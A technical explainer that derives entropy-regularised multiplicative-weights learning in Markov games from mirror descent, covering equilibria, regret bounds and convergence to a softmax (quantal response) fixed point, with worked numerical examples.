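# Entropy-regularised multiplicative-weights learning in Markov games and its convergence to a quantal response equilibrium

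## Markov games, policies and equilibria

Entropy-regularised multiplicative-weights learning lets several agents learn at the same time in a shared environment. In every state, each agent has a probability for each of its actions. It updates these by multiplying each probability by the exponential of that action's estimated value, so that actions with higher estimated values become more likely. An entropy term, which rewards randomness, keeps the probabilities away from zero. In some classes of game, the agents' policies converge to a quantal response equilibrium, where each agent's policy is a softmax (an exponentially weighted choice) of its own action values given the other agents' policies.

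The method is a form of self-play, in which copies of a learner improve by playing each other. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, list Go, poker, Stratego and Diplomacy as games where self-play made superhuman agents possible. They also cite recent work that treats training language models on human feedback as a two-player game.

### A game with one decision

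In a matrix game, two players each pick an action without seeing the other's choice, and a table gives the payoff for every pair of actions. The game is zero-sum if one player's winnings always equal the other's losses. In that case one table is enough for both players. The running example is a zero-sum matrix game whose table lists the row player's winnings.

| | Column player: first action | Column player: second action |
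|---|---|---|
| Row player: first action | 2 | −1 |
| Row player: second action | −1 | 1 |

If the row player commits to any single action, the column player has a reply that makes the row player lose 1, so both players should randomise.

Suppose the column player chooses its first action with probability q. The row player's first action then earns 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 on average, and its second earns −q + (1 − q) = 1 − 2q. The row player will choose the action with the larger payoff, so the column player chooses q to minimise that payoff. The first payoff rises with q and the second falls, so the larger one is smallest when 3q − 1 = 1 − 2q, which gives q = 0.4. Both row actions then earn 0.2. The payoff table is symmetric, so the same calculation gives a probability of 0.4 for the row player's first action.

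When both players choose their first action with probability 0.4, neither can do better by changing its own probabilities alone. That makes the pair a Nash equilibrium, and 0.2 is the value of the game. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, credit John von Neumann's 1928 work with the guarantee that every zero-sum matrix game has such a solution once players may randomise. (They have the first player minimise a loss, where the example here has it maximise a payoff. Flipping the signs translates one into the other.)

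### Adding states

A Markov game, or stochastic game, is a game that the players play over a sequence of states. It has these ingredients:

- a finite set of states s, and a finite set of actions for each player i;
- a reward r_i(s, a) for each player, which depends on the state and on the joint action a, meaning everybody's actions together;
- transition probabilities P(s′|s, a), which give the chance that the next state is s′;
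- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, which shrinks a reward t rounds ahead by γ^t.

In each round, the players observe the state, act simultaneously and receive their rewards, and the game moves to the next state. With a single state and discount factor γ = 0, only the current round's rewards count, so the Markov game reduces to a matrix game.

Shapley (1953) introduced the model in *Stochastic Games*. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley's own games stop with positive probability at every step (*Stochastic game*, Encyclopedia of Mathematics). This is equivalent to discounting, since a game that continues with probability γ after each round has the same expected total reward as an endless game with discount factor γ.

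A Markov game can also have a finite horizon, ending after exactly H rounds. Rewards and transitions may then differ from round to round, and so must policies, since actions in the last round cannot affect future rewards. The finite horizon makes values easier to compute, because one can set all values after round H to zero and work backwards.

A policy π_i(a|s) is the probability that player i takes action a in state s. It looks only at the current state and ignores how play got there. Once every player has a policy, player i's value function is its expected discounted reward from each starting state:

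V_i(s) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r_i(s_t, a_t), starting from s_0 = s ].

The joint Q-function applies the same idea to a state together with a joint action:

Q_i(s, a) = r_i(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) V_i(s′).

The second term can change the equilibrium. Suppose the running example is one state of a larger game with γ = 0.5, in which the pair of second actions leads to a state worth 2 to the row player and every other pair leads to a state worth 0. The lower-right entry becomes 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and the other three stay the same. The equilibrium moves from 0.4 to 0.5, and its value rises from 0.2 to 0.5. So a learner with wrong estimates of later states will move towards the wrong policy in the current state, even if it knows the immediate payoffs exactly.

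The marginal Q-function Q_i(s, a_i) is the average of the joint Q-function over the other players' current policies. In each state it has one entry for each of player i's own actions, and it is the only Q-function that multiplicative-weights methods need. With ten players who have ten actions each, a player's joint Q-function has ten billion entries per state, while the marginal one has ten.

### The others as part of the environment

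If the other players hold their policies fixed, player i can average the rewards and transitions over their actions. This leaves a Markov decision process, the standard single-agent problem of reinforcement learning. In *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, Neyman states this equivalence and David Blackwell's classical result that a finite discounted Markov decision process has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. To check whether a player could gain by deviating, it is therefore enough to solve this single-agent problem, without considering deviations that use memory or randomness.

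The other players' policies may change between episodes, so Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, define a new induced decision process for each player in each episode. In the running example, when the column player chooses its first action half the time, the row player's two actions earn 0.5 and 0. If that probability falls to 0.3, they earn −0.1 and 0.4, so the row player's best action switches from the first to the second even though the payoff table is the same.

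### Equilibria and the distance to them

A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium of a Markov game if no player can raise its value in any state by changing only its own policy. A stationary policy depends only on the state. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022) credit Shapley with first proving that two-player zero-sum Markov games have an equilibrium in stationary policies, and Arlington Fink with extending the result to many players and arbitrary rewards (*On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*).

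In the two-player zero-sum case there is a convenient measure of how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium. Write V for the row player's value. The duality gap at a state s is

max over π_1′ of V(s; π_1′, π_2) − min over π_2′ of V(s; π_1, π_2′).

The gap is the row player's payoff if it switches to a best reply, minus its payoff if the column player does so instead. It equals the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating, and it is zero exactly at equilibrium. For a whole Markov game, *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Cen, Chi and colleagues, 2022) takes the largest gap over all states. In the running example, if both players choose evenly between their actions, the row player earns 0.25 on average. It could get 0.5 by always playing its first action, and the column player could hold it to 0 by always playing its second. The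 gap is therefore 0.5.

In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibria may differ but they all have the same value. In a common-interest game, every player receives the same reward, and the difficulty is coordination. For example, suppose two players each choose between two actions and get 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. It is an equilibrium for both to choose the first action, for both to choose the second, or for both to choose uniformly at random, which earns each player only 0.5 on average. General-sum games put no restriction on the rewards, and computing even an approximate Nash equilibrium in them is believed to be intractable in the worst case.

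For general-sum games, theorists often settle for a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), a joint distribution over play that no player would gain by ignoring in favour of a fixed alternative. In the matching game, suppose a public coin selects "both first" or "both second". A player who follows the coin earns 1, while one who ignores it and always chooses the first action earns 0.5 on average. The resulting distribution is a CCE, but it isn't a Nash equilibrium because the players' choices are not independent.

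### Entropy and KL divergence

The Shannon entropy H(p) = −Σ p log p, with natural logarithms, measures the randomness of a distribution p. It is zero when one action has probability 1 and largest when all actions are equally likely. The equilibrium policy (0.4, 0.6) has entropy 0.673, just under the two-action maximum of log 2 ≈ 0.693.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), measures how far p lies from q and is zero only when they are equal. The order of p and q matters, so it is not a distance in the usual sense. For p = (0.4, 0.6) and q = (0.9, 0.1), KL(p‖q) is 0.751 and KL(q‖p) is 0.551. KL(p‖q) is infinite if q gives zero probability to an action that p uses, so a learner that limits its steps by KL divergence should keep every probability above zero.

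### What an independent learner sees

Independent learners update from their own payoffs and the shared state. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar define a strict version in which players may not observe one another's policies, losses or value functions, and may not share random numbers. Other authors call such learning uncoupled or decentralised. Its main appeal is that it scales, since nobody has to collect every player's policy in one place or synchronise the players.

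The line between learning with and without communication is hard to draw exactly. As Fiegel and colleagues point out, one player's loss depends on the other's actions, so a player could in principle send messages by choosing actions in an artificial pattern. They also explain that a player that sees its opponent's moves can estimate every entry of the payoff table, solve the estimated game and play the solution, while a player that doesn't see them can learn only from its own results.

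Independent learners can receive full-information or bandit feedback. Under full information, each player receives its exact marginal Q-value for every action, while under bandit feedback it receives only the reward of the action it took. In a Markov game, a bandit learner has to estimate Q-values from a trajectory of states, its own actions and its own rewards. Suppose the column player in the running example mixes evenly. A row player with full information receives the pair (0.5, 0). A bandit learner that tries its first action sees either 2 or −1. It needs many such rounds to estimate the average of 0.5, and the column player may have changed its policy by then.

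### The average of play and the latest play

Much of the classical theory concerns the average of the players' policies over time. It rests on regret, the difference between what the best fixed policy would have earned over T rounds and what the player did earn. Take a zero-sum matrix game and write u(x, y) for the row player's expected payoff. The two regrets are

row: max over x of Σ_t u(x, y_t) − Σ_t u(x_t, y_t),

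column: Σ_t u(x_t, y_t) − min over y of Σ_t u(x_t, y).

Adding the two players' regrets cancels the sums of actual payoffs. Because u is linear in each player's policy, the remainder is T times the duality gap of the two average policies. So if both regrets grow more slowly than T, the average policies approach equilibrium. Plain multiplicative weights achieves regret of order √T, so the duality gap of the average policies shrinks like 1/√T.

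None of this implies that the players ever play anything close to equilibrium. In the running example, when the column player plays its first action with probability above 0.4, the row player shifts towards its own first action. Once the row player's probability is also above 0.4, the column player shifts towards its second action and its probability falls below 0.4. The row player then shifts back towards its second action, and the cycle repeats. Cai and colleagues note that many standard learning algorithms cycle like this or behave chaotically, even in simple zero-sum games.

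When a policy is a small table, it is practical to output the average policy. For larger policies, *The Harder Path* notes that it is unclear how to average policies represented by neural networks. Averaging the networks' weights does not average their action probabilities. In principle, one could keep every past network and pick one at random before each game, but the storage grows with training. *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025) adds that an average keeps the influence of poor early policies, which matters most for a learner that starts from scratch. In general-sum games, low regret for every player makes the average of joint play approach a CCE. This is a correlated distribution, so players may need to agree on a common random draw from the training history to play it afterwards.

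Researchers are therefore interested in last-iterate convergence, which *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games* (2025) defines as the learners' strategies themselves approaching the set of equilibria over time. A player can then stop training and use its current policy. Some guarantees, however, hold only for the final round of a run whose length the players fixed beforehand. Cai and colleagues observe that such a guarantee is easy to obtain by running any low-regret method for T − 1 rounds and then playing the average strategy in round T. They ask for a bound that holds at every round.

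Their own construction makes the average the last iterate by having each player play its running average. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's mixture, the player can use subtraction to recover the payoffs it would have faced against the opponent's un-averaged policy, and feed those to the underlying algorithm. This works well for matrix games, but every player must still average its own policies, a step that fails for a large network.

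## Deriving the multiplicative-weights update from mirror descent

A player's best action can change when another player changes its policy, so a learner that puts all its probability on its current best action may be wrong by the next round. It needs a rule that shifts probability towards better actions but limits the size of each update. Mirror descent is a general method for deriving such rules, and it gives multiplicative weights when KL divergence is used to limit the update.

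### Mirror descent with a Bregman divergence

Start with an ordinary optimisation problem: minimise a convex function f over a convex set X. For policies, X is the probability simplex, meaning all vectors with non-negative entries that sum to 1. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient, and Farina (2025), in *Projected gradient descent and mirror descent*, points out that the result may quickly leave X. Projected gradient descent repairs this by moving to the nearest point of X after each step. If g_t is the gradient at the current point x_t, the step and the projection together amount to

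x_{t+1} = argmin over x in X of { ⟨g_t, x⟩ + (1/2η) ‖x − x_t‖² },

where ⟨g, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The first term is a linear approximation of f (up to a constant), and the second is a charge for moving away from x_t.

Mirror descent changes the charge. Pick a strictly convex function ψ and define its Bregman divergence as

B(x, y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ⟨∇ψ(y), x − y⟩.

This is the height of ψ at x above the tangent plane that touches ψ at y. A convex function never dips below its tangent planes, so B is never negative. The mirror descent step is

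x_{t+1} = argmin over x in X of { ⟨g_t, x⟩ + (1/η) B(x, x_t) }.

With ψ(x) = ½‖x‖², the divergence is ½‖x − y‖² and the step is projected gradient descent again.

In *Tutorial on Mirror Descent*, Nemirovski (2012) dates the general scheme to 1979. The standard early reference is his 1983 book with David Yudin. Their version maps x_t to ∇ψ(x_t), takes the gradient step in that second "mirror" space, and maps the result back, with no explicit distance penalty. In *Mirror descent and nonlinear projected subgradient methods for convex optimization*, Beck and Teboulle (2003) proved that this version and the one with the penalty generate the same points.

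For policies, the usual ψ is negative entropy, ψ(p) = Σ p log p. Its gradient has entries log p + 1, so

B(p, q) = Σ p log p − Σ q log q − Σ (log q + 1)(p − q)

= Σ p log p − Σ p log q − Σ p + Σ q

= Σ p log(p/q).

The last line uses the fact that p and q both sum to 1, and the result is KL(p‖q). The mirror map sends a policy to its vector of log-probabilities (plus a constant), so an additive step in the mirror space multiplies the probabilities.

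### Solving for the next policy

Take one player in one state, with current policy π_t and Q-values Q. The player is maximising, so the gradient enters with a plus sign. Multiplying the objective by η, the next policy solves

maximise η Σ Q(a)π(a) − Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π_t(a)), subject to Σ π(a) = 1.

Attach a Lagrange multiplier λ to the constraint and set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

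ηQ(a) − log(π(a)/π_t(a)) − 1 − λ = 0.

Solving for the logarithm and exponentiating gives

π(a) = π_t(a) exp(ηQ(a)) · exp(−1 − λ).

The last factor is the same for every action, and the probabilities must sum to 1, so it equals 1/Z_t with Z_t = Σ_b π_t(b) exp(ηQ(b)). The update is therefore

π_{t+1}(a) = π_t(a) exp(ηQ(a)) / Z_t.

Every entry is positive if π_t is, so the constraint that probabilities be non-negative takes care of itself.

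Substituting the solution back into the definition of KL divergence gives an identity that holds for any policy π:

η⟨Q, π⟩ − KL(π‖π_t) = log Z_t − KL(π‖π_{t+1}).

The left side is the objective. The right side is largest when KL(π‖π_{t+1}) is zero, which happens only at π = π_{t+1}, so π_{t+1} is the unique maximiser. The regret proof below relies mainly on the same identity.

*The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012) surveys how researchers in machine learning, optimisation and game theory kept rediscovering this idea. Its main version multiplies by 1 + ηQ(a) instead of the exponential, though the paper states it for costs, with the sign flipped. The two factors are nearly equal for small η.

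### One step with numbers, and why KL suits probabilities

With three actions, a uniform initial policy, Q = (1, 0, 0) and η = 0.5, the update multiplies the first weight by exp(0.5) ≈ 1.649 and leaves the other two unchanged. After normalising, the policy is about (0.452, 0.274, 0.274).

The Euclidean step adds ηQ to the policy, which gives (0.833, 0.333, 0.333). These entries sum to 1.5, so projecting onto the nearest point of the simplex subtracts 1/6 from each and gives about (0.667, 0.167, 0.167). A second step with the same Q-values gives exactly (1, 0, 0), while two KL steps give (0.576, 0.212, 0.212). No finite number of KL steps reduces an action's probability to zero, which matters for bandit learners because they get no information about an action they never try.

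The step sizes in the two rules have different units, so the larger Euclidean jump is not a fault in itself. The rules differ in what they treat as a small change. Euclidean distance is the same for moving one action from 0.50 to 0.51 as from 0.01 to 0.02, provided the other entries move by the same amounts. KL divergence depends on the ratios of new to old probabilities, so it is larger for the doubling than for the 2% increase. As a result, the KL step multiplies the odds between two actions a and b by exp(η(Q(a) − Q(b))), whatever the current policy is. Adding a constant to all the Q-values therefore leaves the update unchanged.

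The KL error bound also grows more slowly with the number of actions. Beck and Teboulle showed that the KL divergence of any policy from the uniform one is at most log n for n actions. They also showed that negative entropy is strongly convex in the ℓ1 norm, which makes the error bound depend only on the gradient's largest absolute entry. The Euclidean bound depends on the gradient's length, which can be √n times that entry. The KL bound is therefore smaller by a factor of about √(n/log n). For 1,000 actions this factor is about 12, so the Euclidean guarantee needs about 145 times as many steps for the same accuracy. These are worst-case bounds, and the Euclidean rule may do fine on a particular problem.

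Multiplicative updates are also slow to restore an action whose probability has become very low, because each update can only multiply the probability that remains. In a state with two actions, an action at probability 0.001 whose Q-value is now 1 higher than the other's takes 14 updates at η = 0.5 to get back to one half. This is a handicap in a game, where the best action keeps changing, and it is one reason to add an entropy term.

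### Many states

The value of a policy in a Markov game depends on its choices in every state at once. To apply mirror descent, one needs the gradient of the value with respect to each probability π(a|s), with the other players' policies held fixed:

∂V(s_0)/∂π(a|s) = d(s) Q(s, a) / (1 − γ).

Here Q is the player's marginal Q-function. The discounted visitation distribution d(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s) is the share of discounted time that play spends in state s after starting in s_0.

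A naive mirror descent step charges the same KL price in every state. The step size in state s is then effectively ηd(s)/(1 − γ), so learning crawls wherever play seldom goes. With γ = 0.9, a state with d(s) = 0.5 would get a step of 5η and a state with d(s) = 0.01 a step of 0.1η. The remedy is to weight the KL term in each state by the same factor as the gradient:

maximise Σ_s [d(s)/(1 − γ)] · { ⟨Q(s,·), π(·|s)⟩ − (1/η) KL(π(·|s)‖π_t(·|s)) }.

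The policy in state s appears only in the term for state s, and multiplying that term by a positive number doesn't move its maximum. So the weights drop out and the problem splits into one small problem per state, each with the solution already derived:

π_{t+1}(a|s) ∝ π_t(a|s) exp(ηQ(s, a)).

In *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Cen and colleagues (2021) cancel the visitation weight by building it into the step size, and note that the resulting rule is the same for every starting state. A state that play never reaches has weight zero, so the objective doesn't determine the policy there, but by convention the same rule is used. The cancellation matters for independent learners because the visitation distribution depends on every player's policy, and an independent learner can't see the other players' policies. With the weight cancelled, it needs only its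 own Q-values, although those still depend on what happens in later states.

Standard convergence proofs for mirror descent assume that the objective is convex (or concave, when maximising), and the value function isn't, because probabilities from different rounds multiply each other. Lan (2021), in *Policy Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning*, gets around this for a single agent with the performance difference lemma:

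V^{π′}(s) − V^{π}(s) = (1/(1 − γ)) · E over s′ ~ d^{π′} of ⟨Q^{π}(s′,·), π′(·|s′) − π(·|s′)⟩,

where d^{π′} is the visitation distribution of the new policy π′ from s. Apply the identity from the previous derivation twice, with π = π_{t+1} and π = π_t, and subtract:

η⟨Q, π_{t+1} − π_t⟩ = KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t) + KL(π_t‖π_{t+1}) ≥ 0.

Every term in the lemma is then non-negative, so with exact Q-values no update lowers the value of any state, whatever the step size. Lan also bounds the remaining error after k updates by a constant divided by k. As η grows without limit, the update picks the best action in every state, which is classical policy iteration.

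In a game, this argument applies to each player only while the other players' strategies stay fixed. In the running example, both players start by mixing evenly and update simultaneously with η = 0.5. The row player's probability of its first action rises from 0.5 to 0.562, which would raise its payoff from 0.25 to 0.281 if the column player's strategy did not change. But the column player, whose Q-values are (−0.5, 0), lowers its probability of its first action from 0.5 to 0.438 in the same round, so the row player's payoff falls to 0.231.

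### The same rule as natural policy gradient

Reinforcement learning researchers usually meet this update under another name. Represent a policy by unconstrained numbers θ(a), with π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Σ_b exp(θ(b)), as a neural network's output layer does. For a single state, the gradient of the expected Q-value ⟨Q, π⟩ with respect to θ(a), with Q held fixed, is

g(a) = π(a)(Q(a) − ⟨Q, π⟩).

Ordinary policy gradient adds ηg to θ. The factor π(a) in g makes learning slow for rare actions: if a good action has probability 0.001, its parameter moves about a thousandth as far as it would if the step depended only on the gap in Q-values. Zhan and colleagues cite a result by Li and co-authors that softmax policy gradient can need a number of steps exponential in the number of states.

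Natural policy gradient, due to Sham Kakade (2002), first multiplies the gradient by the (pseudo-)inverse of the Fisher information matrix F. This matrix describes how much the policy changes, in KL terms, when the parameters change a little: for a small change δ, the divergence is about ½ δᵀFδ. For a softmax policy its definition works out to F = diag(π) − ππᵀ. Multiply F by the vector Q:

(FQ)(a) = π(a)Q(a) − π(a)⟨π, Q⟩ = g(a).

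Q solves Fw = g. The other solutions are Q plus a constant, and adding a constant to every θ(a) leaves a softmax policy unchanged. The natural gradient step is therefore θ_{t+1} = θ_t + ηQ, up to a constant, and exponentiating gives π_{t+1} ∝ π_t exp(ηQ). With many states, d(s) appears in both the gradient and the Fisher matrix and cancels, leaving a factor of 1/(1 − γ) that the step size can absorb.

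Zhan and colleagues credit Neu and co-authors (2017) with first interpreting natural policy gradient as mirror descent. *Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) writes out the natural gradient for each player of a one-state game. When the entropy term is set to zero, each player runs multiplicative weights on its own marginal payoffs. The equivalence is exact for a table of parameters, but with a neural network that shares parameters between states, a natural gradient step can only approximate the per-state update.

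### The same rule as follow-the-regularised-leader

Apply the update repeatedly from a uniform start with a constant step size. The exponents add up, and

π_{t+1}(a) ∝ exp(η Σ_{k≤t} Q_k(a)).

By the same Lagrange calculation, this is the policy that maximises

⟨Σ_{k≤t} Q_k, π⟩ + (1/η) H(π),

where H is the Shannon entropy. This method goes by the name follow-the-regularised-leader. The "leader" is the action with the best total so far, and the entropy term keeps the player from following it outright. Arora and colleagues describe multiplicative weights in similar terms, as a soft version of fictitious play, a method from the 1950s in which each player best-responds to the history of its opponent's play. The entropy term here has a fixed weight while the sum of Q-values grows, so if one action stays ahead its probability still goes to 1. The regularised update of the next section behaves differently.

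Follow-the-regularised-leader matches mirror descent here because the step size is constant. Suppose a player with two actions sees Q_1 = (1, 0) and then Q_2 = (0, 1), using η = 1 in the first round and 0.5 in the second. Mirror descent weights each Q-value by the step size of its own round, so the log-odds of the first action end at 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Follow-the-regularised-leader applies the latest step size to the whole history, so the log-odds end at 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0, an even mixture. A proof for one method may therefore not carry over to the other when the step size decreases.

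### The regret bound

Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, give reasons to learn a game by repeated play even when linear programming could solve it. The payoff matrix may be unknown or too large. The opponent may also be weak, and then a learner can earn more than the value of the game. They wanted a guarantee that holds against any opponent, which a regret bound provides.

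Let Q_1, …, Q_T be any sequence of payoff vectors with entries between −1 and 1. An opponent may choose each Q_t after seeing π_t. The player starts from the uniform policy and uses a constant η ≤ 1. Rearranging the identity from the derivation gives, for any fixed policy π,

η⟨Q_t, π⟩ = log Z_t + KL(π‖π_t) − KL(π‖π_{t+1}).

Sum over all T rounds. Each KL term cancels with its neighbour, apart from the first and the last. The first is KL(π‖π_1), which is at most log|A| for |A| actions because π_1 is uniform. The last enters with a minus sign, so dropping it only raises the right side:

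η Σ_t ⟨Q_t, π⟩ ≤ log|A| + Σ_t log Z_t.

It remains to compare log Z_t with what the player earned. For x ≤ 1, exp(x) ≤ 1 + x + x², and log(1 + y) ≤ y, so

log Z_t ≤ η⟨Q_t, π_t⟩ + η² Σ_a π_t(a) Q_t(a)² ≤ η⟨Q_t, π_t⟩ + η².

Substitute this, divide by η and rearrange:

Σ_t ⟨Q_t, π⟩ − Σ_t ⟨Q_t, π_t⟩ ≤ log|A|/η + ηT.

With the best fixed π, the left side is the regret. Whenever the player earns noticeably less than π would have, its policy moves closer to π in KL divergence. This can happen only a limited number of times because the divergence starts at no more than log|A| and cannot fall below zero. The ηT term comes from taking steps of finite size.

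The bound is smallest when η = √(log|A|/T), where it equals 2√(T log|A|). With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most about 303, or 0.03 per round. With 1,000 actions over the same number of rounds, the bound is 526. If η stays fixed as T grows, the average regret per round need not vanish, and the bound on it falls only to about η.

### What the bound gives in a zero-sum matrix game

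The two players' regrets sum to T times the duality gap of their average policies. In the running example, payoffs lie between −1 and 2. Subtracting 0.5 from all of them leaves the update and the regret unchanged and puts every entry within 1.5 of zero. The regret bound is then 2 × 1.5 × √(T log 2) per player, so the duality gap is at most about 5/√T. Reaching a gap of 0.1 takes at most 2,500 rounds, and a gap of 0.01 at most 250,000.

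Freund and Schapire also turned the regret bound into a short proof of von Neumann's minimax theorem. Let the row player learn by multiplicative weights while the column player always picks the reply y_t that hurts it most. Write x̄ and ȳ for the average policies, and Δ for the row player's average regret. Then

min_y max_x u(x, y) ≤ max_x u(x, ȳ) ≤ (1/T) Σ_t u(x_t, y_t) + Δ ≤ min_y u(x̄, y) + Δ ≤ max_x min_y u(x, y) + Δ.

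The third inequality holds because y_t was the worst reply to x_t, so no single y does better against the whole sequence. Since Δ goes to zero as T grows and the opposite inequality is immediate, the two ends must be equal in the limit. The middle of the chain also shows that x̄ and ȳ are approximate solutions of the game. Their later journal article, *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999), also uses KL divergence to analyse the algorithm. Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, credit that article with the 1/√T rate for average policies.

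In the same set-up, Arora and colleagues prove a slightly stronger result. With n actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, if the opponent always plays its best reply, at least one of the policies the learner played is within ε of optimal after about 4 log n/ε² rounds. That policy comes from the round in which the learner did best, which the proof does not show to be the last. The result does not cover the case where both players learn by multiplicative weights, because the opponent then does not best-respond in every round.

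When two such learners play each other, the regret bound restricts only sums over rounds. A row player in the running example that alternated between 0.2 and 0.6 would average 0.4 without ever playing 0.4. Plain multiplicative weights does cycle, and a better regret analysis of the same rule can't stop the cycling.

Markov games raise a further difficulty, even for averages. For a single agent, the performance difference lemma expresses the total shortfall against the best policy as a sum of per-state regrets, weighted by how often the best policy visits each state. These weights stay the same from round to round. When other players are also learning, their changing policies change the weights between rounds. A player can then have low regret in every state and still do much worse overall than the best fixed policy.

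## Adding entropy: the regularised update and its softmax fixed point

Two players who both use plain multiplicative weights keep cycling because nothing draws them towards a particular policy. An entropy term in each player's objective draws them towards one.

### Deriving the update

In a state with Q-values Q, let the player maximise

⟨Q, π⟩ + τH(π),

where H is the Shannon entropy and τ > 0 is the temperature. At τ = 0 only the payoff counts. As τ grows, the best policy gets closer to uniform.

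Mirror descent needs the gradient of this objective at the current policy π_t. The derivative of the entropy with respect to π(a) is −log π(a) − 1, so the gradient's entry for action a is Q(a) − τ log π_t(a) − τ. The final −τ is the same for every action and drops out when the player normalises. What remains is the Q-value plus a bonus of −τ log π_t(a), which is large for rare actions. Putting this sum in place of Q(a) in the multiplicative-weights update gives

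π_{t+1}(a) ∝ π_t(a) exp(η(Q(a) − τ log π_t(a))) = π_t(a)^(1−ητ) exp(ηQ(a)).

This regularised update differs from the plain rule only in the exponent 1 − ητ on the old probability. An exponent between 0 and 1 brings probabilities closer together. For example, with ητ = 0.25 and equal Q-values, a policy of (0.9, 0.1) becomes about (0.839, 0.161) after one step.

The natural policy gradient step of Sun and colleagues, with the entropy term included, gives the same rule. In softmax parameters, it is θ_{t+1} = (1−ητ)θ_t + ηQ, up to a constant. Each step therefore shrinks the old parameters towards zero, where the policy is uniform, before adding the new Q-values scaled by η.

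### Keeping the entropy exact

The derivation above replaces the entropy with its linear approximation at π_t. It is just as easy to keep the entropy itself, in which case the next policy maximises

η⟨Q, π⟩ + ητH(π) − KL(π‖π_t).

With a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint that probabilities sum to 1, the condition for a maximum is

ηQ(a) − ητ(log π(a) + 1) − log π(a) + log π_t(a) − 1 − λ = 0.

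Collecting the terms in log π(a) gives (1+ητ) log π(a) = log π_t(a) + ηQ(a) + constant, so

π_{t+1}(a) ∝ [π_t(a) exp(ηQ(a))]^(1/(1+ητ)).

Now write η̄ = η/(1+ητ). Then 1 − η̄τ = 1/(1+ητ), and the exact update becomes

π_{t+1}(a) ∝ π_t(a)^(1−η̄τ) exp(η̄Q(a)).

This is the linearised update with step size η̄. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) calls the exact form magnetic mirror descent and proves the equivalence for other Bregman divergences too. Step sizes from papers that use different forms are therefore not directly comparable. With τ = 0.5, for example, a step size of 0.5 in the exact form matches 0.4 in the linearised form.

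The two forms differ when the step size is large. Since η̄ is always below 1/τ, the exponent in the exact form stays between 0 and 1 for every η. In the linearised form, the exponent turns negative once ητ exceeds 1. The update then overshoots, and if ητ exceeds 2 it diverges even with fixed Q-values. Take Q = (1, 0, 0) and τ = 0.5, with a uniform starting policy. At η = 5, the linearised update moves the log-ratio between the first and second actions to 5, then −2.5, then 8.75, while the exact update approaches its limit steadily. The remaining derivations use the linearised form with ητ < 1, which covers every exact update after rescaling.

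### The softmax fixed point

Suppose the Q-values stay fixed and the policy has stopped changing. Setting π_{t+1} = π_t = π gives π(a) ∝ π(a)^(1−ητ) exp(ηQ(a)). Dividing by π(a)^(1−ητ) leaves π(a)^(ητ) ∝ exp(ηQ(a)), and raising both sides to the power 1/(ητ) gives

π(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/τ).

This is the softmax of Q at temperature τ. The step size has cancelled, so it affects how fast the policy converges but not the policy it converges to.

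The softmax is also the unique maximiser of the regularised objective. Call it π*, and write Z = Σ_b exp(Q(b)/τ). Since Q(a) = τ log π*(a) + τ log Z, any policy π satisfies

⟨Q, π⟩ + τH(π) = τ log Z − τ KL(π‖π*).

The right side is largest when the KL divergence is zero, which means π = π*. Any other policy falls short of the best regularised payoff by exactly τ times its KL divergence from the softmax.

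The speed of convergence follows from the log-ratio L_t = log(π_t(a)/π_t(b)) between any two actions. Normalising doesn't affect the ratio, so the update gives

L_{t+1} = (1−ητ)L_t + η(Q(a) − Q(b)).

The limit is L* = (Q(a) − Q(b))/τ. Replacing η(Q(a) − Q(b)) with ητL* and subtracting L* from both sides gives

L_{t+1} − L* = (1−ητ)(L_t − L*).

Each update multiplies the remaining error in the log-ratios between action probabilities by 1 − ητ. For example, take Q = (1, 0, 0) with τ = 0.5, η = 0.5 and a uniform start. The factor is 0.75, and the log-ratio of the first action's probability to that of either other action converges to 1/0.5 = 2.

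| Updates | Log-ratio, regularised | First action's probability, regularised | Log-ratio, plain | First action's probability, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.452 | 0.5 | 0.452 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.545 | 1.0 | 0.576 |
| 3 | 1.156 | 0.614 | 1.5 | 0.691 |
| 10 | 1.887 | 0.767 | 5.0 | 0.987 |
| Limit | 2 | 0.787 | infinite | 1 |

The regularised policy converges to about (0.787, 0.107, 0.107), while plain multiplicative weights converges to (1, 0, 0). Both rules give the same first update because the policy starts uniform, so the entropy bonus is equal for all actions.

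### How old Q-values fade

In a game the Q-values change from round to round. Applying the update repeatedly, starting from π_1, gives

log π_{t+1}(a) = (1−ητ)^t log π_1(a) + η Σ_{k≤t} (1−ητ)^(t−k) Q_k(a) + constant.

The regularised rule gives a Q-value from j rounds ago the weight η(1−ητ)^j, while the plain rule gives it η. As t grows, the sum of the regularised weights approaches η/(ητ) = 1/τ, so the policy approaches a softmax, at temperature τ, of a moving average of past Q-values. The average covers roughly the last 1/(ητ) rounds. With η = τ = 0.5, that is four rounds, and a Q-value's weight halves about every 2.4 rounds.

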